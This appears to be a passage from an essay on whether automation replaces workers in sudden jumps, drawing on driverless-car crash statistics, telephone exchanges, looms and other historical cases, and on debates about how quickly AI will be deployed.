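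Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, found no difference in how badly people were hurt when hit by cars with the systems and cars without them, although earlier braking might have made the remaining collisions milder. They concluded that the systems perform far below their potential and give too little protection at today's speed limits.

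Better sensors would help, but an emergency system also acts very late. A careful driver slows down beside a row of parked vans because a child might step out. A system that brakes only for people it detects can't do this, and one that slowed the car whenever someone might step out would be taking over much of the driving.

### Sharing the driving

Carmakers have tried to go further by letting the car do most of the driving while a person supervises. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Emergency braking counts as Level 0, because it acts only for a moment, and at Level 1 the car continuously controls either its speed or its steering. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the research institute of the American motor insurers, describes the higher levels:

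| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and stays ready at all times |
| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Sits at the wheel and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

Level 2 systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise are widely available. Level 3 cars are very rare, Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and Level 5 does not exist.

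The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the trouble with the middle levels in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft long before anyone sold such cars. Like Licklider, she saw designers leave the operator whatever they could not automate, though they had automated the rest because they thought the operator unreliable. The operator's job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People can't keep their attention for much more than half an hour on something that hardly ever changes, and their skills fade when they don't use them. Yet they take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary operation.

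This gets worse as the machine improves. A driver who has to correct the car every few miles will stay alert, but one who has to correct it once in 10,000 miles may go most of a year without practice and then have seconds to respond. In the formula for warnings, the driver's response time *r* rises as the machine improves, so λ can fall.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. With ten seconds' notice, the fastest driver would have about eight seconds left to deal with a problem, while the slowest would not yet have taken over. At 70 mph, a car travels about half a mile in 25.7 seconds, so to allow for the slowest driver, a Level 3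 car would have to recognise from that distance that it couldn't handle what was ahead, which itself takes a good deal of judgement.

Handovers also go wrong on real roads. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites an analysis of 114 automated-vehicle crashes in California. The most common kinds included rear-end collisions at junctions and crashes in which the driver had chosen to take control.

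There is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Lane centring, which steers continuously and is a main component of Level 2 systems, showed almost no benefit beyond that of drift correction in the PARTS data. Compared with cars that had no lane system, cars with lane centring ran off the road 4.4% less often, and cars that only corrected drift did so 5.3% less often. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 10.6% and 9.2%. The data showed which cars had lane centring but not whether drivers had switched it on, so the analysis could have missed a benefit that occurs only when the feature is in use. IIHS warns that supervising these systems is so monotonous that people's attention flags, and that many drivers trust the systems too much.

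### Why Google gave up on handovers

Google's car project ran into the same problem with its own staff, according to its monthly report for October 2015. In autumn 2012 the project lent cars to employees, who drove to the motorway themselves and then let the car take over in a single lane. They signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was recording them. They liked the system and found their commutes less tiring, but they soon stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

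The team considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It cited a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. It also doubted that someone who had just taken over would understand the traffic well enough to act correctly. It decided to build cars that could make a whole journey without human intervention.

Waymo first opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in Phoenix. For about eight years, its system improved while ordinary drivers could not use it, because the developer judged the most advanced form of help unsafe. This is the situation the uneven skills argument assumes. Other carmakers judged differently and sold Level 2 systems, so drivers could get some help without waiting, but those systems were weaker than Google's and drivers had to supervise them.

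### Crashes without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. They were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 Waymo would expect of human drivers over the same distance. They were in 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so. The table shows the main types of injury crash, whoever was at fault.

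| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The bicycle example has therefore come true on the streets these cars use. Per mile, they injure cyclists about a seventh as often as human-driven cars do. Nine crashes is a small number, so allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about a sixteenth to a quarter.

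Rear-end crashes look like self-driving cars' weak point mostly because other people cause them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them from behind only 40% less often. Comparing the mix of crashes can also mislead because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, a type that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of what is left. Waymo has fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers would, but they make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

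Waymo compiled the comparison itself. It used police records from the same counties, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the injury figures for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It could not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's cars have driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

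A study for IIHS by Teoh and colleagues provides an outside check, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Automated vehicle companies have had to report trivial scrapes that no driver would mention, so the researchers read the description of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered met this standard, so a raw count would be badly misleading. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure for injuries.

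IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The figures differ partly because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and because Waymo gives more weight to busy districts, which raises the human rate it compares itself with. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage, so these results apply only to Waymo's cars.

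### The gap that aids leave

Both comparisons use the ordinary mix of human-driven cars, many of them old. Measuring how much of the improvement remains once drivers have computer help requires comparing driverless cars with people who use modern aids. Waymo (2024) reported such a comparison from the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer liability claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have emergency braking, lane keeping and blind spot warnings, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars.

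These two percentages imply that the newer cars had about 80 injury claims for every 100 among all cars, and that Waymo had 8. Replacing an average driver with Waymo would cut claims by a factor of 12.5, and replacing a driver in a newer car would cut them by a factor of 10. The drop from 100 to 80 may exaggerate what the aids had achieved, because people who buy new cars may drive more carefully than others.

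The next table gives similar estimates for single types of crash. It starts from 100 crashes with human drivers and applies the measured effect of the relevant aid. That effect comes from the PARTS result for running into the vehicle ahead and from the Swedish results for hitting cyclists and pedestrians.

| Crash or claim | With driver aid | Driverless | Gap without aid | Gap with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
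| Running into the vehicle ahead | 51 | 9 | 11 times | 5.7 times |
| Injuring a cyclist | 79 | 14 | 7.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Injuring a pedestrian | 92 | 7.5 | 13 times | 12 times |
| Injury claims, newer cars | 80 | 8 | 12.5 times | 10 times |

The first three rows combine studies from different places with different definitions, so they are only approximate. Some cars in the human comparison group already have the aids, so the true gap for a driver with an aid is probably a little larger than the table shows.

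For cyclists, the 5.7-fold gap corresponds to a λ of about 0.18, far below the 0.6 in the invented example. A human driver's slowness is not the main cause of this loss, since emergency braking activates without the driver. The system in an ordinary car is cheaper and simpler than a robotaxi's, and it is allowed to do much less. Carmakers could narrow the gap by fitting better sensors, without automating the rest of driving.

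The aids look better when measured by the number of crashes prevented. Of every 100 crashes in which a driver would hit the vehicle ahead, emergency braking alone avoids 49 and driverless cars avoid 91. For crashes with cyclists, the figures are 21 and 86. By this measure, a good part of the improvement in rear-end crashes came while a person was still driving, although 5.7 times as many of these crashes still happen with emergency braking as with driverless cars.

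That jump is large compared with earlier progress. Between the 2015 and 2023 models, the share of crashes that emergency braking failed to prevent fell from about 56 in 100 to 47, or roughly 2% a year. At that pace, a further 5.7-fold reduction would take around 80 years. This is a crude estimate from one short trend, but it is far above the ten years of progress that AI Impacts counts as substantial.

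Much of the remaining safety gain comes from situations in which driver aids do little. Junctions account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. It therefore prevents about an eighth of all crashes, and even a perfect version would prevent only about a quarter.

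None of this proves that the machine sees or reacts better than a good driver. Human averages include people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, so a machine that merely drove like an alert, sober person all day would also have far fewer crashes. Waymo compares its cars with this kind of driver in simulations, but can't in crash statistics, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and sober. Constant attention may be the hardest ability for a machine to give a human driver, because the machine can supply it only by driving, and the person then stops paying attention.

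### Remote help and gradual rollout

Waymo's taxis have replaced the driver at the wheel, but they don't yet complete every journey on their own. When a car meets something unusual, it can request information about its surroundings from a remote human agent, and the company says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The person complements the machine, which keeps control of steering and braking, where a delay would be dangerous, and uses human judgement when it has time to wait.

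This works because a car in a city can often slow down or stop while it waits for help. Stopping has its own risks, and Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped taxi. Remote help is useless if the car doesn't recognise that it needs any, or if the danger passes in seconds. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian beneath it, whereas a human driver would probably have stayed still. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but this situation called for fresh judgement. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed it in December 2024.

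Waymo opens each city in stages. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel. They then drive without one, first for employees only, then for invited members of the public, and finally for everyone. In Houston, the company admitted people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 people had ridden. In July it was preparing to remove the specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Motorways come later. In August, anyone in Dallas could already hail a car on ordinary streets, but the company was still about to begin driverless tests on motorways there.

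So far, driverless cars cover too few miles to change national accident statistics much. In the IIHS study, people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years that Waymo drove 50 million, or more than 4,000 miles for every driverless one. Waymo later reported driving over 4 million miles a week. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at that pace Waymo's driverless cars account for roughly one mile in 15,000.

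## Did earlier automation replace people in one step?

Driverless taxis are too recent to show how a whole country changes over from people to machines, but older technologies have had time to complete that change. Some worked alongside people for decades, while others replaced them on a date announced beforehand in the local paper. We can compare these technologies by asking which ability made each machine worth having, whether people could use it while they still had the job, what changed suddenly, and whether the sudden change happened in one workplace or across the country.

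### Weavers and bank tellers

Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that during the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. An hour of labour therefore produced about 50 times as much cloth at the end of the century as at the start, which is growth of about 4% a year if spread evenly.

The power loom's main advantage was speed, and weavers could use that speed because a loom kept running without them until something needed attention, so one person could mind several. A human driver can't use a computer's speed in this way. As machines took over more of the work, the skill of coordinating several looms became more valuable, and late in the century weavers' wages rose sharply compared with other workers'.

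The number of factory weavers also grew. Labour per yard fell to a fiftieth, so keeping the same number of weavers busy required 50 times as much cloth. Cloth became so cheap that people bought even more than that. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen finds a similar pattern in steel and cars. Automation added jobs while lower prices attracted many new buyers, and reduced jobs once demand was satisfied.

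The power loom helped some weavers but replaced those who wove by hand at home, who could not use its speed. Their wages collapsed when the looms spread in early nineteenth-century Britain and stayed low for decades, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026).

Bank tellers kept their jobs for a similar reason. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and between 1988 and 2004 the average city branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of city branches by 43%. Together, these changes imply about 7% fewer city tellers, compared with 35% fewer if the number of branches had stayed the same. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of tellers nationwide was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

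Cash machines took over simple transactions rather than making tellers faster at them, and left tellers to deal with small businesses and sell financial services. They also let customers get cash outside office hours. At a branch open 35 hours a week, the first machine immediately raised the hours when customers could get cash almost fivefold. That improvement took decades to spread across the country, as banks installed more than 400,000 machines.

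The decline in tellers came later, from a different technology. *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, from the Burning Glass Institute, reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010. According to the Richmond Fed, the number of bank branches peaked at over 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline to online and mobile banking, which let customers bank without visiting a branch. Even so, the decline in tellers has been gradual, at around 2% a year. There were still 339,200 tellers in 2025, and the Bureau expects 13% fewer by 2035.

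### Airliner cockpits

In the 1940s a long-distance airliner might have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Radio operators left first, once good voice radio let pilots talk to the ground without someone who knew Morse code. Navigators followed as electronic aids improved. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, carried an inertial navigation system that worked out the aircraft's position from its own movements. Flight engineers, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems, disappeared from new long-distance designs during the 1980s. The 747-400 of 1989 flew without the flight engineer that the original 747 had needed.

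In each case the machine replaced a specialist completely and helped the pilots who remained. Pilots could use nearly all of the machine's ability (in the model's terms, λ was close to 1), because an aircraft's position over the ocean and the fuel in its tanks change slowly enough for someone to read them from a display and decide what to do.

The crew still shrank in steps, and each step was proportionally larger than the last. Going from five people to four cuts the crew by 20%, from three to two cuts it by 33%, and from two to one would cut it by half. But airlines kept flying their older aircraft, with a flight engineer at a separate panel, for many years after they bought the first two-pilot models. The average crew size therefore fell slowly, even though each new design removed a whole job at once.

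### Telephone exchanges

Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, on 4 June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why replacing the operators took so long.

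*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) explains that a telephone company prepared for two or three years to automate a local switchboard, then cut its wires and connected the automatic equipment within a few minutes. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually changed over all at once, while larger ones went exchange by exchange. Using newspaper reports and census records for nearly 3,000 cities, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% after a changeover and never recovered. The total number of operators fell less, by nearly half, because callers still needed them for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

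The quality of telephone service did not jump in the same way. Automatic switches did not match operators in speed and accuracy until about 1917, and adopting them had modest effects on service and prices. Their main advantage was in handling large networks. A network of *n* telephones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 telephones. As a city grew, its operators had to learn more switchboard positions and pass each call through more hands, so the number of operators grew faster than the number of customers.

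Operators could make little use of this ability themselves. AT&T built semi-mechanical switchboards so that manual and automatic exchanges could pass calls to each other. But as long as every caller spoke to an operator first, somebody had to answer and take down the number, and a faster switch would not have shortened that step. At busy times an operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, or one every 12 to 18 seconds.

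### Why half an automatic exchange may be worse than none

Operators also timed calls, wrote out the bills and helped people who didn't know the number they wanted. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and prices around them. Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can prevent partial automation. Each of a firm's activities, such as billing, involves a task of its own and a task common to all of them, such as connecting calls. Automating either task saves α/2 (half of alpha), and doing both by the same method, whether by hand or by machine, saves a further β (beta). The running cost of each activity is then:

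- with neither task automated: 1 − β
- with only the common task automated: 1 − α/2
- with both automated: 1 − α − β

If α and β are both 0.2, automating only the common task raises the activity's cost from 0.8 to 0.9, while automating everything cuts it by a quarter, to 0.6. Whenever β is greater than α/2, automating only the common task loses money even if the machines are free.

This is a problem for AI Impacts' claim that new technology can usually complement people first. Even if people could in principle use a machine's ability, a firm may do better to wait and change everything at once. But the model is an extreme case because it makes one task part of every activity. AT&T's semi-mechanical switchboards show that some mixing of manual and mechanical work was practical.

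AT&T had to make extensive changes to introduce dialing. Callers in big cities would ask for an exchange by name and then give four digits, but a dial had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, and use newspapers, radio and cinema to teach people how to dial.

Once AT&T knew how to do all this, small towns still had little reason to change. In Feigenbaum and Gross's account, the savings grow with the square of the number of customers, so an exchange with ten times as many customers saves about a hundred times as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least partly changed over, compared with 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Britain's state-owned service took from 1912 to 1976 to change over, and Australia's took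 from 1912 to 1991, so AT&T's near-monopoly probably doesn't fully explain the slow pace in the United States.

In *Goodbye, Operator*, Price (2019) gives more weight to wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War and made AT&T reconsider its use of operators. But Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities changed over sooner where young women were harder to hire. Price also notes that small independent companies adopted automatic switching first, because the early equipment cost more per customer as a network grew. The advantage of large cities therefore appeared only after AT&T improved the machines.

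### Sudden in a town, slow in a country

These local changes barely showed in the national figures. During the 1920s and 1930s, one town after another lost half its operators in a single night while the national total rose. The United States had about 178,000 telephone operators in 1920 and about 342,000 in the middle of the century, according to Price. The number fell below 250,000 by 1960 and to 40,000 by 1984.

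By a rough calculation, growth in calls more than made up for the operators that machines replaced. The share of AT&T's telephones with dial service rose from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940, or about 3 percentage points a year. If each changeover halved the operators needed, dial service reduced the number needed nationally by only about 1.5% a year. Meanwhile, the number of calls rose sixfold between 1902 and 1937, or about 5% a year.

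### Lift operators

Buildings switched to automatic lifts one at a time. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* dates the automatic lift to 1900 and says that Americans took about five more decades to feel comfortable using one. For lifts, the ability that mattered was running safely without an attendant. Operators could use parts of this technology, such as equipment that stopped the lift level with the floor, but its main benefit was not needing an operator. When a building's owner removed the operator, the owner stopped paying those wages at once, and the ride was much the same.

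*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) tracks the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census through to 2010. Bessen found only one clear case of automation eliminating an occupation, that of lift operators. Some other occupations also disappeared, but for different reasons. For example, fewer people wanted boarding houses, and newer technology made telegraph operators obsolete. Bessen concludes that automation is nearly always partial.

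That count is a weak test of whether machines replace people in one step, because an occupation can remain in the census long after machines have replaced nearly everyone in it. Telephone operators are not counted among the occupations that automation eliminated, because some still have jobs. Yet by 2019 the American telecommunications industry employed only 1,460 of them, and many of the others had lost their work in a changeover that took minutes.

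### Horses

A motor vehicle cannot make a horse stronger or faster, so λ is zero for the horse. Yudkowsky cited horses to argue against Christiano's view that the old worker is replaced gradually. He is right about a single owner, because a delivery firm that buys a van gets the van's full speed on the first day.

The people who worked with horses were in a different position, because a farmer could drive a tractor. Many farms kept both horses and tractors for years, ploughing with the tractors and using the horses for lighter jobs. Bessen classes the car's effect on horse-related trades as obsolescence, not automation, and notes that new jobs often replaced the old ones, as when carriage makers gave way to car-body makers. So whether engines replaced workers or helped them depends on whether we count the horse or the driver as the worker.

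Tractors also spread slowly. Price cites research by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, who found that rising wages were the main reason American farmers gave up horses. Real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950 after decades of stagnation. A farmer who switches when the tractor becomes slightly cheaper than the horses gets much more pulling power but saves little money at first. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, too, the gain from switching is small at first and comes later as the machines improve.

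The table compares the cases.

| Old worker | Machine's main advantage | Could people use it first? | What changed suddenly | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory weaver | Speed | Yes, by minding several looms | Nothing large | Most of a century |
| Bank teller | Cash at any hour | No, but they shared the work | Access to cash at one branch | Decades |
| Navigator, flight engineer | Constant measurement | Yes, the pilots could | Crew of each new design | Decades |
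| Telephone operator | Coping with large networks | Very little | Operators needed in one town | 59 years at AT&T |
| Lift operator | Running unattended | Only in part | Wages for one lift | About 50 years to gain acceptance |
| Horse | Power and speed | No | Pulling power on one farm | Decades |

AI Impacts' explanation, that people use a machine's abilities before it replaces them, fits weaving and cockpits well, but not telephone exchanges or horses, where the local change was abrupt. There was no sudden national change in those cases because the machines took decades to reach everyone.

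### How rare are large jumps?

AI Impacts objected in 2018 that replacement is common but large jumps in progress are rare. At the time, it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress. This statistical objection does not depend on why large jumps are rare.

AI Impacts has since found many more cases of sudden progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden progress and chose measures with enough historical data. They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years' progress, caused by 63 separate events. Many of the jumps were in patchy data, so the researchers also judged which ones clearly broke with the past trend. Ten events caused clear breaks worth at least a century of progress.

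About a third of the trends had a jump of this size, but that overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers picked trends where they suspected a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It estimates that about four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and warns that even this may be too high. Grace concluded from the larger survey that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The objection still holds, but it is weaker than it was in 2018.

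### What caused the ten largest

Some of the ten have nothing to do with replacement. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, apparently because he thought it was a good idea, and the ship never filled its holds. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, compared with a previous record of about one mile. The German army accepted its poor accuracy because the aim was to frighten Parisians. The others in this group are an Egyptian pyramid, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons and a new kind of superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance.

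The remaining four of the ten largest jumps are the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. In each, a new way of crossing an ocean overtook an older one that could not use the new one to get faster. These four jumps therefore involved replacement, and λ was zero in all of them.

This matters because the objection averages over every kind of replacement. Across the trends in the survey, large and clear jumps occurred about once per trend every thousand years. Suppose that a typical trend also sees 20 replacements of one method by another in that time, and that four in ten large jumps happen at a replacement. The chance that any given replacement brings a large jump is then 0.4 in 20, or 2%. But suppose the older method could borrow the new one's ability in all but two of the replacements, and all the jumps at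 replacements come from those two. The chance for each of them is then 20%. The figure of 20 replacements is invented, and the survey has too few cases to supply a real one. The example still shows that jumps can be rare overall and fairly likely when nobody can use the new ability beforehand.

None of the ten events involved a machine taking over a person's job. The closest case in the survey is probably Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793. AI Impacts' best guess is that it increased the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day by as much as 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the records are poor. Two earlier gins seem to have brought jumps of over a thousand years each, though this may only mean that the researchers lack data on what came before them. Other methods of cleaning cotton remained in use for at least 60 years after Whitney's gin appeared. The survey did not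 examine telephone switching or lifts, so it provides little direct evidence about replacing people.

### Jumps that look like new products

AI Impacts admits that it may have missed some jumps caused by replacing people, because it left out jumps from zero. A town's changeover to dialling was a jump from zero, since residents went overnight from dialling none of their own local calls to dialling nearly all of them.

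AI Impacts answers that an important new feature should also improve some broader measure that people were already tracking. The first transatlantic cable took the number of transatlantic telegrams from zero to one, but it also greatly reduced the time a short message took to cross the ocean, and the survey included that reduction. With dialling, the older measures of service and price changed only modestly, so excluding it as a new product would not have hidden a large jump in the telephone service itself.

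The check works only where somebody measured the same thing before the new technology arrived. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may have systematically overlooked very broad measures of what unusual new technologies do. To detect the jump from cash machines, for example, a researcher would need pre-1970s records of how long people waited for money when the banks were shut, and banks had little reason to keep them.

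## Could full replacement arrive before partial help has spread?

Tools that help people can spread as slowly as telephone switches and tractors did, which is a problem for AI Impacts' reply. If a machine that needs no person arrives while few people use these tools, most of its advantage will still be new to everyone else.

### The sonic boom

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this objection in 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, couldn't operate a computer as a person does, and couldn't work on a problem for days. Firms had to do what Aschenbrenner called "tons of schlep", or tedious work, to get much value from such a model, because they had to change their procedures and build software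 to connect it to everything else.

Aschenbrenner expected developers to remove most of these handicaps by 2027. The result would be the "drop-in remote worker" that Toner doubts, an AI system that joins video calls, messages its colleagues and works independently for weeks to finish a project. Firms already know how to take on a remote employee, so they would have to change little to use one. He thought it plausible that fitting the weaker models into firms' work would take longer than developing the stronger one. Firms would then still be getting little from the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the jump in economic value, which he called a "sonic boom", "could be somewhat discontinuous". Axios cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he invests in AI and so has an interest in the matter.

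If the uneven skills argument is right, abilities will jump. Aschenbrenner instead expects abilities to follow steady trends, with a jump only in what firms get out of them. That jump could happen even if a machine reached human level in every skill at the same time.

Suppose an office produces twice as much once it has reorganised around a weaker model, and four times as much with drop-in workers. If 10% of offices reorganise each year and the drop-in worker arrives after three years, average output has risen only from 1 to 1.3. If every office takes on drop-in workers within the next few months, the average roughly triples, to 4. It would only have doubled, from 2 to 4, if all the offices had reorganised first. But if drop-in workers also spread to just 10% of offices a year, the average rises from 1.3 to about 1.6 in the first year. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on strong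 AI spreading quickly as well as weak AI spreading slowly.

There is some evidence that weak AI spreads slowly. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Their companies were paying customers, so they had probably got further in adopting AI than most.

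It is less clear that strong AI will spread quickly. Anthropic's AI agents already join staff discussions and schedule meetings, much as Aschenbrenner described. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so a firm that adds agents quickly may still have to wait for people to read the results.

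### Deployment lag

Christiano considered a version of this argument in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). He accepted that AGI would be much faster to deploy than the AI of the time, but answered that a "crappier AGI" would have an intermediate deployment time. If a system can do most of a remote worker's job, a firm needs to rebuild less around it than around a chatbot. Firms would then adopt a series of systems, each easier to deploy than the last, and value would rise in steps too small to count as a jump.

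Whether full replacement could arrive first depends on how quickly deployment times fall. The table gives two invented cases in which a better system appears every year. In both, the systems between the first and the last have deployment times between those two systems' times.

| System appears | Years to deploy, falling slowly | In full use | Years to deploy, falling quickly | In full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
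| 2024 | 7 | 2031 | 7 | 2031 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | mid-2031 | 5 | 2030 |
| 2026 | 6 | 2032 | 3 | 2029 |
| 2027 | 5.5 | mid-2032 | 1 | 2028 |

If deployment time falls by less than a year for each year later that a system is released, the systems come into full use in order and firms improve gradually, as Christiano expects. At exactly one year per year, they all come into full use on the same date. With any faster fall, the strongest system comes into full use first, before firms have finished deploying any of the weaker ones. Aschenbrenner's metaphor fits the case where the dates coincide well, because an aircraft flying at the speed of sound keeps up with its own sound waves, and they reach a listener together.

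Firms can benefit from a system before they finish adopting it. A law firm that has organized its files for one model can use the same files with the next, and may only need to change a setting to switch. The more of this work carries over, the less advantage the newest system has from arriving later, and the closer the outcome comes to what Christiano expects. But a drop-in worker would make some of that work unnecessary, such as building special software to pass documents to a model that couldn't open them itself.

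### Regulation and bureaucracy

In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky attributed much of deployment lag to slow adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". He wrote that people could double the size of the economy by opening borders and building houses. Governments forbid both, and he expected them to forbid AI systems from building houses too. Flawless translation software might arrive years before AGI, but it would not remove the other barriers to trade or to hiring people abroad. He also expected the most advanced prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, so a very powerful system could exist while firms were still adopting weak ones.

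Regulation is as much a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument as for Christiano's. In medicine, a drop-in remote worker would face the same licensing rules as a weaker system, however easily it fits into the hospital's software. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation or social choices could easily slow adoption in medicine and law, and that robotics may take longer. The jump in value he predicts is most plausible for computer work that an employer can reassign without permission from anyone outside the firm.

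A newer essay, *The real AI deploys itself*, argues that sufficiently capable AI could overcome these obstacles without breaking any rules. Skilled people can already ease many of the difficulties of integration, trust and regulation, but they are scarce. An AI company could instead use its own system as a team of superhuman scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists. The argument is persuasive for integration, which is mostly skilled labour, but less so for delays that consist of waiting, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for a year. The essay adds, however, that AI able to learn efficiently from experiments would need fewer of them. If the essay is right, deployment times will fall steeply once AI passes a certain level of ability, as Aschenbrenner's jump requires.

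### Refusal followed by willingness

Christiano's own exception is a sudden takeoff after people who had refused to use AI in AI research become willing. It covers only refusals that have nothing to do with AI's abilities. Other refusals tend to end as AI improves. A firm that avoids AI because it makes mistakes will start using it as the mistakes become rarer, beginning with the tasks where they matter least. A firm that avoids AI because of a law or a fear of leaking secrets may keep refusing while AI goes from slightly to enormously useful. If AI's usefulness doubles every year, ending a one-year refusal brings a 2-fold gain, and ending a five-year refusal brings a 32-fold gain. In the model's terms, λ could have been high throughout the refusal, even though nobody was using AI.

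A whole field can go straight to full replacement only if nearly everyone in it refuses partial help and then changes their minds at about the same time. A single company that accepts partial help will gain steadily and give its rivals a reason to follow. A war or the repeal of a law could change many minds in a day. The leading AI developers don't currently meet this condition, because they already use AI in their own research. The condition is easier to imagine in professions where a single regulator decides for everybody.

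### Why partial automation may not pay

Even when firms are free to use AI, combining it with people can cost more than it saves. People have to find out what a machine has done when they take over from it, and explain what they want when they hand work to it. Like the cost of checking in Demirer and colleagues' model, the cost of these handoffs can lead a firm to automate several steps together and can produce a large gain all at once.

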